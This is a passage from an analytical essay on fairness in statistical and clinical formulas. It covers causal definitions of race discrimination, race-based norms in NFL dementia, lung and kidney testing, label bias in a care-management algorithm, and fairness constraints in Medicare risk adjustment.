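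This objection goes deeper than the familiar complaint that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Kohler-Hausmann argued in an earlier article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, that debates about the practical limits of manipulation miss the point.

Defenders of causal models have answered in several ways. Kusner and colleagues say that changing someone's race is shorthand for many smaller changes, some of which researchers can make. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more calls for interviews than those with Black-sounding names. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) argues that such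 tests manipulate signals of race and not race itself, which is compatible with the view that race is socially constructed. Whether a name counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question.

Mossé and colleagues don't think that signals or perceptions solve the problem, and they want to keep the ordinary claim that race itself causes worse treatment. They compare race to a color. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one because it is crimson and also because it is red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, but red is still a cause. Similarly, race can be a high-level description of many lower-level facts, and changing it just means changing some of those facts. The researcher has to list these facts and say how they make up a person's race.

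This answers the claim that causal models of race are impossible, but it doesn't make it easier to label paths fair or unfair. Suppose an employer marks down graduates of Howard University, a historically Black institution. If attending Howard is part of what makes up race in that setting, the employer is discriminating by race directly. If it is only an effect of race, someone still has to decide whether the path through it is fair. Mossé and colleagues accept that lists of fair and unfair paths involve moral judgments. *what is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, which takes the critics' side, similarly accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, provided they first defend a theory of what race is and what fair treatment would be.

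Some of the most useful calculations don't require imagining that anyone's race is different. Jackson's method models a change in doctors' decisions while keeping patients' race the same. *Racism Counterfactuals in Health Research* describes decompositions as one way health researchers have tried to avoid treating race as a cause that someone could change. A researcher could similarly ask how many poor patients would return to hospital if they got the care that better-off patients with the same illnesses get. That calculation leaves the patients' poverty unchanged, so the researcher doesn't have to decide whether lacking money for prescriptions is an effect of poverty or part of poverty itself.

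## The case for using every variable that improves decisions

Sorting causal paths means tracing where a gap came from. Some researchers instead judge a variable by how decisions made with it affect people. They would include poverty, race or any other variable that improves those decisions.

In the readmissions example, suppose a hospital treats equal numbers of poor and better-off patients and can afford to send a nurse to 100 of them after discharge. The visits prevent one in five of the readmissions that would otherwise occur. If the hospital ignores poverty, about half of the visits go to poor patients. Without visits, 17.5 of the 100 patients would be readmitted, so the nurses prevent 3.5 readmissions. If the nurses visit only poor patients, 20 would be readmitted without visits, so the nurses prevent 4. Poor patients' readmission rate is five percentage points higher, and two of those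 points come from worse care, but counting them here gets those patients more help and doesn't excuse anyone.

### Pareto dominated policies

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) turns this outlook into a mathematical argument against causal fairness rules. Its main example is a college with limited places, where an admissions policy gives each applicant a chance of admission based on their record. A policy is *Pareto dominated* if there is another policy, fitting the same number of places, that everyone considers at least as good and someone considers better. It is *strongly* dominated if everyone prefers the other policy.

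Suppose a college has 80 places and 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Strong applicants have a 90% chance of graduating, and weaker ones 50%. Group A went to better schools and has 50 strong applicants, while group B has 30.

| Policy | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | 40 | 40 | 52.8 |
| Strong applicants only | 50 | 30 | 72.0 |
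| 39 strong applicants from A; 30 strong and 11 weaker ones from B | 39 | 41 | 67.6 |

People can reasonably disagree about which of the last two policies is better, because one produces more graduates and the other admits more of group B. But the last policy does better than the lottery on both counts, so the lottery is strongly dominated for anyone who wants more graduates and doesn't mind more students from group B.

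Nilforoshan and colleagues describe such preferences with a formula:

value of admitting an applicant = chance of graduating if admitted + λ × (1 for the disadvantaged group, 0 for others)

The number λ, which is zero or more, measures how much somebody cares about diversity. The researchers prove that for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy is strongly dominated if it satisfies either path-specific fairness, which blocks the effect of race along chosen routes, or counterfactual fairness, which blocks it along every route. "Almost every" here means, roughly, that a population drawn at random would have no chance of being an exception.

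In their admissions example, the rules are stricter still and leave the college only a lottery. Counterfactual fairness requires an applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance across the records the applicant might have had as a member of the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance of all, that average can equal the highest chance only if each of those records carries the same chance. If a change of race could turn any test score into any other, those records include the record of everyone in the other group, so everyone in that group has the highest chance. Repeating the argument from one of them shows that everyone in the first group has it too. If the college also knew applicants' ages, which race doesn't affect, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

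The researchers also simulated 100,000 applicants. Members of the disadvantaged group had fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowered their preparation and their scores. With λ at ¼, the researchers calculated the best policy under each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, another policy would have admitted more disadvantaged students and produced more graduates.

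### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on everyone agreeing on which applicants are worth admitting at all and how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree only about how to weigh one group against the other.

It also depends on race affecting different people's scores by different amounts. If belonging to the disadvantaged group lowered every member's score by exactly 50 points, the college could satisfy the fairness rule by setting that group's cutoff 50 points lower, and it wouldn't need a lottery. The equations in the earlier pay example have this form, because belonging to the underpaid group always reduces experience by half a year. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such constant effects to be rare, which seems right for test scores. Still, the theorem is a weaker objection to methods that assume constant effects than to the general idea of fairness behind them.

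A more basic reply is that the researchers' formula already rests on a judgment about which gaps matter. It counts how many students from group B get in, but not why fewer of them would graduate. If the college neglects these students once they arrive, their chance of graduating falls, and under the formula the college's own failure becomes a reason to admit fewer of them. A larger λ can make up for this, but choosing λ takes the same kind of moral judgment as deciding which causal paths are fair. The formula also gives the college full credit for students who would have graduated elsewhere if rejected.

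Some people also object to judging admissions by totals. Under the table's last policy, a strong applicant from group A has a 78% chance of admission, while an equally strong applicant from group B is certain to get in. The theorem's "everyone" excludes people who think this is wrong whatever it achieves. The theorem also doesn't address whether the law allows a college to use race this way.

Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to learn what people want and to predict the effects of decisions. Their approach does show how many fewer students would graduate, and how many fewer places would go to disadvantaged students, under a fairness rule. That is a strong argument against adopting such a rule without checking how it affects the people it is meant to protect. But their theorem is about decisions, such as whom to admit, and many disputed formulas set a standard instead.

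### Forecasts and norms

The long dispute over race in medical formulas shows why the difference between a forecast and a norm matters. A *forecast* estimates what will happen to a patient, such as the chance of getting cancer within ten years. A *norm* is the value that counts as healthy for a patient, which doctors compare with the patient's own result.

Researchers can check a forecast against what later happens, but they can't check a norm by how well it fits healthy-looking people, because it can fit them perfectly and still be wrong. If polluted air has damaged the lungs of most people in a group, a norm fitted to that group will match its members closely, and anyone who relies on it will mistake damaged lungs for healthy ones.

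Including race can have opposite effects in forecasts and in norms. A forecast that accounts for a group's worse circumstances shows a higher risk, which usually brings its members more care. Accounting for those circumstances in a norm lowers the standard that members are compared with, which makes their illnesses harder to detect.

### Dementia payments to football players

The National Football League's concussion settlement with retired players pays men who have developed dementia. Its scoring of cognitive tests assumed that Black men start from a lower level than white men. Suppose the norm is 100 points for white players and 90 for Black players, and a player qualifies by scoring at least 20 points below his norm. If a white player and a Black player both score 75, only the white player gets paid.

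The method came from ordinary medical practice. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* traces such norms back to at least the 1990s and to the assumption that race can stand in for social and economic factors that affect test results. The norms have some use in a clinic, because a low score may reflect poor schooling, and a doctor who ignores this may diagnose dementia in a healthy person. But a doctor can also talk to the patient and the family, whereas the settlement turned the norm into a rule for awarding money. According to WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022), experts say the formula was not designed for that purpose.

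Two former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. The league and the players' lawyers then agreed to stop using race norms, "whether Black or White," according to the agreement quoted by Lieff Cabraser (2021), one of the players' law firms. The Los Angeles Times (2022) reported that the revised plan let players ask for rescoring or new tests and could cost the league $100 million or more.

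The administrators first rescored the tests of 646 Black men, and nearly half qualified for benefits. Sixty-one had early to moderate dementia, for which awards average over $600,000. Nearly 250 had a milder form, which entitles them to as much as $35,000 in further testing and treatment. WHYY notes that these men had the strongest cases, so the share who qualify will probably be lower among the thousands of others who can apply.

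The payments compensate players for what they have lost, so the ideal norm would be each player's own score before the damage. Race is a poor substitute, because adjusting for it lowers the norm equally for Black players from rich and poor families and makes no allowance for white players who grew up poor.

### Lung function

Doctors test a patient's lungs by measuring how much air the patient can blow out in one second. They compare the result with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and for a long time also of the same race. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* applied different norms to 3,130 Black people tested in a national survey between 2007 and 2012. The equation for white people gave an average norm of 3.5 liters, and the equation for Black people gave 3.0. The share of these people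 classed as having impaired lungs was 36.9% by the white norm and 9.3% by the Black norm.

A newer equation leaves race out and amounts to a weighted average of the older ones. When researchers applied it in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the number of Black patients with restriction, meaning lungs that hold too little air, rose by nearly 40%. If the whole United States adopted the equation, about 12.5 million people could have their breathing reclassified as impaired or normal. Many of them are white people whose lungs would now count as normal, because the averaged norm is higher than the old one for Black patients and lower for white patients.

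Some evidence suggests that the new labels are better. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients at one medical center. Black patients whom the new equation moved from normal to abnormal had lung function that changed over time much like that of Black patients who were abnormal by both equations. White patients whom it moved from abnormal to normal resembled White patients who were normal by both. So forecasts can help test a norm, although they may not settle the matter. In larger datasets, the old and new equations predict about equally well who will fall ill or die.

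A lower norm for Black patients can also help them. Without race in the equation, Black veterans could receive over $1 billion more a year in disability payments, but about 750,000 more Black adults could fail the lung standard for firefighters, including many who would never apply. Black patients' results would also look worse, which makes surgeons less likely to recommend removing a lung cancer. Someone who judges formulas by their consequences would see this as a reason to set a separate cutoff for each decision. A surgeon, for example, needs to know whether the patient will survive the operation, and a norm for healthy lungs is only a rough guide to that.

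### Colorectal cancer

The best case for including race comes from predicting who will get colorectal cancer. When doctors decide whom to screen, they ask patients whether anyone in their family has had the disease. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) examined how useful the answers were for 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black.

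Black participants were more likely than white participants to get colorectal cancer within ten years (1.5% versus 1.3%), but less likely to report a family history of it (5.9% versus 8.4%). They were also more likely not to know their family history, so some Black patients with affected relatives had records that made their risk look low.

The researchers fitted one formula without race and another that included race and let the effect of family history differ between the groups:

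| Formula | Effect of reported family history on the odds, white participants | Same effect, Black participants | Black share of the half at highest predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without race | × 1.26 | × 1.26 | 66.1% |
| With race | × 1.80 | × 1.02 | 74.4% |

Without race, the formula gives family history the same weight for everyone. That weight is too low for white patients and too high for Black patients, for whom reporting no family history is very weak evidence of low risk. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer that white participants had, and the formula without race underestimated the Black participants' risk.

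Including race hardly improved the formula's ability to rank Black participants by risk. The score rose from 0.608 to 0.611, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Including race helped more by bringing predicted risks closer to actual risks in both groups, so more Black patients would pass a given threshold for screening.

Race is useful here mainly because family history is poorly recorded. If doctors asked every patient about their relatives with equal care, including race would improve the formula less. Zink and colleagues also warn that including race can do harm when a formula predicts a biased outcome, such as spending used as a proxy for need.

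Critics also worry that using a race term means judging individuals by their group's average, and that it can make a social category look biological. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* sets out this worry alongside the case for accuracy. The worry matters less when the prediction leads to an offer of screening than when a high predicted risk leads someone to refuse treatment.

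### Kidney function and the transplant list

Doctors usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. They could measure the filtering rate directly with more trouble, so the estimate is neither a forecast nor a norm. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, older equations raised the result for Black patients by about 16%, on the theory that Black Americans have more muscle and so more creatinine.

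The increase mattered most near a cutoff. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to about 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. If a blood test gave an estimate of 18, a white patient could start at once, but a Black patient's estimate was raised to 18 × 1.16 = 20.9, so they had to wait until their kidneys got worse.

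In 2021, experts introduced an equation for estimating kidney function that doesn't include race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned equations that include race for its purposes in July 2022. Over the next six months, OPTN recorded 6,629 new Black kidney candidates, compared with 6,605 before the change. Six months is a short time for a disease that progresses over years, but the new equation clearly didn't cause a large, immediate increase in new candidates.

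The ban also did not help people who had already lost time. So from January 2023, the network required hospitals to find Black candidates whom the old equation had delayed and to request credit for the lost time. HealthDay (2026) describes a study of the policy by Khazanchi and colleagues, which found that 21,119 candidates had received credit by June 2025, with a median of 1.7 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, while the rate for everyone else did not change significantly. Both rates then declined at the same pace. The study compares rates before and after the policy, so something else could have caused part of the rise, though that cause would have had to affect mainly Black candidates.

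Some patients who were owed time did not receive it. At the hospital in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible patients got credit, and 104 lacked the old laboratory results they needed to prove their claim. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* also reports that transplant centers differ in how consistently they use the policy.

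Only candidates whom the list records as Black can get the credit, so a network briefing, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), proposed that hospitals keep written procedures for confirming each candidate's race. The network had to remove race from the kidney equation and then use it to repair the damage. Someone who looks at consequences can support both steps, while someone who opposes race as a variable in general would have to reject both or explain the difference.

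### Rules and recommendations in 2026

A growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from formulas that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Much of this change comes from professional advice, such as the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society's advice against using race in lung function equations. The American Medical Association's guides, which most US states use to judge workers' claims for lung damage, still recommended race-based equations in 2025, but the next update is due to drop them (Mass General Brigham, *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function*).

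Kidney medicine has gone further, because the transplant network can enforce its ban. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly outside transplantation. In June the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations urged doctors and pharmacists to use estimates without race when making medication decisions.

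Federal policy has also turned against using race in transplant decisions, for different reasons. In a rule effective July 1, 2026, CMS wrote that these decisions should follow medical criteria within the network's framework and "should not be made on the basis of race." The Federalist (2026), a conservative outlet, quotes the passage and presents it as ending a Biden administration policy. Its effect on the waiting-time credit is unclear, because the credit depends on race but is part of the network's own framework. A Black veteran is also suing the organization that operated the waiting list, alleging that inflated kidney scores delayed his transplant. A federal judge in Georgia let the case go ahead in February (Caulder (2026), in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*).

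A general preference for formulas without race is better suited to formulas that set norms than to those that make forecasts. In colorectal screening, this preference would take Black patients out of the high-risk group that Zink and colleagues' formula puts them in.

### When one number is both

When a score has only one use, the distinction settles whether to adjust. A cancer forecast that only decides whom to screen should include race for as long as race makes up for bad records, while a cognitive norm that only decides who gets compensation should leave race out. Lung equations are harder to settle because doctors, employers and insurers use the same result for different purposes.

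An expected readmission rate raises the same difficulty because it can serve as a forecast or a standard. For poor patients, 20% is the right forecast when a hospital is choosing whom a nurse should visit, but it is too lenient a standard when Medicare sets fines.

The obvious solution is to use two formulas. A hospital can include poverty when it plans visits, whether or not Medicare does when it sets fines. But the hospital needs more than a good forecast, because the patients at highest risk aren't always the ones a visit would help most. For example, a nurse can sort out a confused prescription but can't heat a patient's flat. To choose well, the hospital has to know what a visit would change, which means answering some of the causal questions that forecasting risk doesn't require.

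If we judge by consequences, whether the readmission fine should adjust for patients' poverty depends on whether leaving poverty out does more to improve poor patients' care or to take money from the hospitals that treat them. Even a perfect forecast of readmissions under the present formula couldn't settle that, because hospitals may behave differently under another formula.

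## The case for changing the target instead of the variables

If a model predicts the wrong outcome, help will go to the wrong people, even if adding every useful variable makes the forecast more accurate. A model's *label* is the recorded outcome it learns to predict. *Label bias* is an error built into that record, as when a formula meant to find the sickest patients learns to predict their medical bills. People who start from this problem think designers should decide what to predict before debating which variables to use.

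The best-known example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and use commercial software to choose them. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. The researchers examined one tool at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software automatically marked patients with scores in the top 3% for the program, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone in the top 45%.

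The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results also showed worse diabetes, anemia and kidney function in Black patients than in white patients with the same score.

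The reason is that hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still have trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to mistrust and to how doctors treat Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

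To see how much the label mattered, the researchers fitted three new formulas to the same records, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
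| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients who would qualify. The paper also reports a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this comes from a different exercise, in which the researchers took the original software's ranking and swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This larger increase shows how far the ranking was from one based on patients' actual illnesses, which can't be known in advance.

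Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black, and choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%. Changing the label did much more. The software's manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own records of 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a label that combined illness with cost. Predicting this label from the same inputs cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

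### Why adding race doesn't repair the label

Suppose a group of equally ill patients each need $10,000 of care a year. White patients make up 80% of the group and get all the care they need. Black patients make up the other 20% and get $8,000 worth.

| Formula | Figure for white patients | Figure for Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts spending, with race | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| Predicts spending, without race | $9,600 | $9,600 |
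| Predicts need | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Including race makes the spending forecast perfect but reproduces the whole shortfall, while leaving it out spreads the shortfall over everybody. A designer could also include race and calculate every figure as if the patient were white, which gives $10,000 for each patient. But that formula no longer forecasts actual spending, so the designer has in effect changed the target.

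Including race helped in the colorectal cancer study because doctors recorded cancer, the outcome, more reliably than family history, one of the inputs. When a score predicts medical costs, the outcome itself is flawed, and better inputs only reproduce that flaw more accurately. Obermeyer and colleagues expect similar problems with crime records, which partly reflect where police look, and with hiring formulas that learn from supervisors' ratings. Preferences used to train a reward model could be flawed in the same way.

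Readmission counts have the same problem. If a poor patient needs to return to the hospital but can't get there, the count records a success.

### Payment above past spending

Medicare pays private Medicare Advantage plans a fixed sum for each member and sets spending targets for *accountable care organizations*, groups of doctors and hospitals that take responsibility for a set of patients. The payments and targets both depend on a formula that predicts a person's spending from factors including age, sex and diagnosed illnesses. Medicare fits the formula to what it spent on similar people in the traditional program.

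A higher prediction from the spending formula brings in more money. Adding race would lower the predictions for Black and Hispanic patients, which would take money from whoever treats them. Adjustment usually has the opposite effect, as when adding poverty to the readmission formula would protect hospitals that treat the poor.

McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2023) argue in *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* that the risk adjustment formula should support the payment system's goals, which include equity but not accurate prediction of spending. If Medicare pays exactly what it used to spend on a neglected group, a plan has no extra money to improve that group's care. They conclude that payments for historically disadvantaged groups must exceed current spending.

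The existing formula already does this to some extent because it leaves race out. *Adding Social Factors to Risk Adjustment Not Enough to Reach Health Equity* (McNulty, 2023) reports, from claims and patient surveys for 2012 to 2017, that Medicare spent $574 less a year on Black patients and $1,462 less on Hispanic patients than on white patients of the same age and sex, with the same diagnoses, in the same county. The formula therefore overpredicted spending by $376 for Black patients and $1,264 for Hispanic patients, and underpredicted it by $198 for white patients. Adding race would make the predictions more accurate by removing those surpluses.

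Black and Hispanic patients reported worse general and mental health than comparable white patients, and more difficulty with daily activities, so they don't appear to need less care. If they did, a surplus would be hard to defend.

Wallace, Lollo and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization Among Black and White Medicaid Enrollees*, found similar underspending among nearly two million people on Medicaid in three states. After adjusting for demographic characteristics and illness, they found that Medicaid spent $413 less a year on Black adults than on white adults. The gap was $317 when they also compared people who used the same doctor or clinic. Black adults had fewer primary care visits and more emergency visits, which suggests that at least some of their needs went unmet. Those with diabetes filled fewer prescriptions for it, although those with high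 blood pressure filled more.

McWilliams and colleagues found smaller surpluses for less-educated patients and for communities with many Black, Hispanic or less-educated residents. Leaving a variable out is thus an unreliable way to send money to a group, because nobody chooses the size of the surplus. It depends on how much the formula happens to overpredict that group's spending.

### Fair spending targets

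In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) let policymakers choose the surplus and then build it into the formula. They used the 2018 diagnoses of 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare, all 65 or older and not on Medicaid, to predict each person's spending in 2019. Their starting formula closely copied Medicare's own and included 86 groups of illnesses and each person's county.

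The key measure is *net compensation*, a group's average predicted spending minus its average actual spending. A positive figure means a plan would receive more for the group than traditional Medicare spends on it.

The researchers tried two sets of targets. For the first, they fitted a separate formula to white patients only, using age, sex, county, the number of diagnosed illnesses and whether the person had first joined Medicare because of a disability. They then used it to predict what Medicare would have spent on patients in four other groups if it had treated them like similar white patients. For the second, they raised each group's payment by 5% of average spending, or $417, because Medicare pays a bonus of that size to highly rated plans.

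| Group | Actual spending | Net compensation under the existing type of formula | Extra payment to match similar white patients | Net compensation at that target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | $9,043 | −$448 | $300 | −$148 |
| Asian or Other Pacific Islander | $5,868 | $1,513 | $604 | $2,117 |
| Black | $7,734 | $691 | $518 | $1,209 |
| Hispanic | $6,550 | $1,088 | $513 | $1,601 |
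| Non-Hispanic white | $8,557 | −$129 | None | Not fixed |

Even with the surplus that a formula without race gives Black patients, its payments for them fall $518 short of what Medicare would spend on similar white patients. One likely reason is that Medicare has been spending too little on people with illnesses common among Black patients, which makes those illnesses look cheap to treat. The formula then underpays for those illnesses even though it doesn't include race.

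American Indian and Alaska Native patients are an exception to the general pattern. The existing type of formula pays $448 less than Medicare spends on them, so adding race would raise payments. The first target, which is based on white patients, would still leave payments $148 below current spending, because these patients cost more than white patients with the same number of recorded illnesses. If the aim is to pay more than current spending for every disadvantaged group, that target doesn't achieve it for these patients, and neither does the extra $417, which leaves payments $31 below current spending.

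### Constrained regression and post-processing

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible. *Constrained regression* does the same but considers only weights that meet the targets. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, write out problems of this kind. In their notation, the problem that Reitsma and colleagues solve is:

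minimize over θ: Σₖ (Yₖ − Σₚ θₚXₖₚ)²

subject to: (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} (Σₚ θₚXᵢₚ − Yᵢ) = t_g, for each of the four groups g

and: Σₖ Σₚ θₚXₖₚ = Σₖ Yₖ

Here Yₖ is what Medicare spent on person k. Xₖₚ is item p in that person's record, such as a diagnosis of diabetes, and θₚ is the weight on that item. The first condition sets the net compensation of group g, which has n_g members, to its target t_g. For Black patients, t_g is $1,209. The second condition keeps total predicted spending equal to total actual spending, so any extra money for one group comes from others.

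X does not include race. The statistician needs to know each patient's race only while fitting the formula, to check the average for each group. Once the weights are fixed, Medicare can calculate a payment without knowing the patient's race.

Suppose 20% of patients are Black and the rest are white. Diabetes affects 60% of the Black patients and 35% of the white patients, or 40% of patients overall. The formula pays a base amount for everyone plus an amount for diabetes. To raise the average payment for Black patients by $500 without spending more in total, the regression can raise the diabetes amount by $2,500 and lower the base by $1,000. The average payment then changes by 0.6 × $2,500 − $1,000 = $500 for Black patients and by 0.35 × $2,500 − $1,000 = −$125 for white patients. But the payment for a white patient with diabetes rises by $1,500, and the payment for a Black patient without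 diabetes falls by $1,000.

The alternative is *post-processing*, which keeps the weights unchanged and corrects the results afterward. Medicare would add $500 to the payment for each Black patient and subtract $125 for each white patient, whatever their health.

The real data covered 86 groups of illnesses and thousands of counties, so each weight changed much less than in the example. The median change in payment for an illness was a cut of $14, and half of the changes lay between a cut of $68 and a rise of $30. Reitsma and colleagues prefer constrained regression to post-processing because it generally sent more money to people of every race in counties with more poverty and similar disadvantages.

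Neither method made the predictions noticeably worse. The original formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending among people whose records the researchers held back for testing. Constrained regression with the first set of targets explained 12.6%, and the other versions still explained 12.7%. The average error was originally $8,359 and rose by at most $21.

These figures are less reassuring than they look because spending varies so much between individuals, with a standard deviation of $18,581, that moving a few hundred dollars between groups hardly affects the overall fit. For the same reason, good fit can't show whether a target is right. The researchers also measured fit against past spending, whose fairness is in dispute, so some loss of fit would not be a reason to reject a fairer formula.

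Adding variables is still the most common remedy when a formula underpays for a group. In two tests on Medicare data, economists found it less effective than either constrained regression or altering the spending records before fitting the formula. The Netherlands uses constrained regression to set payments for people with several chronic illnesses.

### England's formula for general practices

England has a similar problem with how it funds family doctors. The Carr-Hill formula, introduced in 2004, determined about three-fifths of payments to general practices in 2024/25, according to the Health Foundation's *General practice funding in England*. It estimates each practice's workload largely from the care similar patients have used in the past.

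According to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, the formula accounts for patients' age and sex, further needs linked to illness and death rates, patient turnover, care-home residents, rural location and local staff costs. Practices get extra money for new patients, for example, because new patients have more consultations. But a patient who gives up trying to get an appointment creates no recorded workload, so a shortage of doctors in a poor area can look like low need.

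The Health Foundation finds that the formula allocates more to practices in deprived areas, so the common criticism that it ignores poverty goes too far. The Nuffield Trust's *Fairer funding for general practice in England* argues that the formula still fails to adjust for health needs linked to deprivation, and that most other payments to practices favor richer areas. Gault (2025), in *GP funding to undergo six-month review*, cites Health Foundation research suggesting that practices in more deprived areas receive nearly 10% less per patient than those in affluent ones.

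Adding deprivation to a formula fitted to past consultations would help only if deprived patients have been getting more appointments than their recorded age and illnesses predict. If they have been getting fewer, it would cut their practices' funding, just as adding race would cut Medicare's payments. The Nuffield Trust therefore wants a new formula to adjust for unmet need. Pulse's *Carr-Hill GP formula should be updated to reflect morbidity and deprivation* describes researchers' new weights, which allow for unmet need and each practice's capacity to see patients. Workload payments would range from £99.75 per patient in the least deprived tenth of practices to £108.18 in the most deprived tenth, and the total would rise by 11.6%.

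In October 2025 the government announced a six-month review to find a new formula (*Patients in poorer areas to get better access to GPs*). In March 2026 a health minister, Stephen Kinnock (2026), told Parliament that the first phase would probably end that month. Any change would still need a decision by ministers and talks with the doctors' union.

### Who sets the target

A designer who stops predicting spending has to say what the right amount of spending would be. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that a program could reasonably select patients by total cost, avoidable cost or illness, and that the choice strongly affects who gets in. None of the three identifies the patients whom extra nursing would help most.

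The new target can carry some of the old bias. A count of chronic illnesses includes only diagnosed ones, and people with poor access to care are less likely to get a diagnosis. Reitsma and colleagues say their estimates of the gap in spending are probably too small for this reason. One remedy is to ask patients about their health, as McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2025) propose in *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment*. They found that survey answers could shift payments in a way that supports equity, although some people don't respond and small samples make the results less precise.

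Using white patients as the standard also assumes that Medicare spends the right amount on them, and some of that spending may be waste. That standard is especially doubtful for the Asian and Pacific Islander group, which would get the largest increase under the first target. Its members had fewer diagnosed illnesses than white patients, and 2.3% of them died during the year, compared with 4.0% of white patients. They were about a year younger on average, and missed diagnoses could explain part of the difference in illness, but low spending on them is weaker evidence of neglect than low spending on Black and Hispanic patients who report worse health.

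A fixed budget creates another difficulty, because post-processing to the first target would then reduce payments by about $68 per white patient, lowering that group's net compensation from −$129 to −$197. For patients in the other four groups, plans would receive what similar white patients cost, but for white patients they would receive less than that. This would go slightly beyond equal payment for equal recorded illness. Someone might defend it as an allowance for missed diagnoses, but it is a further choice. The cut would also be as large for poor white patients as for rich ones. If new money funded the change instead, Reitsma and colleagues estimate that Medicare Advantage spending would rise by less than 2%. On annual spending of $450 billion, that is less than $9 billion.

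Reitsma and colleagues leave the choice of targets to policymakers, after wide consultation. Small decisions at that stage can have large effects. *Evaluating Policy Changes for Adjusting Payment to Address Health Disparities* (Powell, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2024) shows how revisions to one Medicare formula for helping disadvantaged patients move money from some areas to others. These choices are political, but predicting past spending also involves a political judgment, because it accepts the amounts that earlier decisions produced.

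### Whether the money reaches patients

An insurer that receives a higher payment for some patients doesn't have to spend it on them. If a plan receives $1,209 more for each Black member than Medicare used to spend, it can profit by continuing to provide too little care.

McWilliams and colleagues expect the surplus to make plans compete for these patients by offering better benefits. But in slides for a 2025 event, published by NAACOS (2025), an association of accountable care organizations, McWilliams says that limited competition lets plans pass on only part of any overpayment. Medicare's formula already pays a surplus for Black and Hispanic patients, yet Reitsma and colleagues note that gaps in access to and use of care persist in Medicare Advantage. They say a new formula would need other policies alongside it to make sure the money helps patients.

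This objection doesn't apply to the software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. If the new label moves a patient above the cutoff, the patient gets into the program directly, without an insurer deciding how to use a payment. The case for changing the target is therefore stronger when a score allocates a service than when it allocates money to a third party.

### Legal limits on using race

US courts apply their strictest test when a government treats individuals differently by race. The government must show that it has a compelling purpose and that its rule is narrowly tailored to that purpose. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina failed this test.

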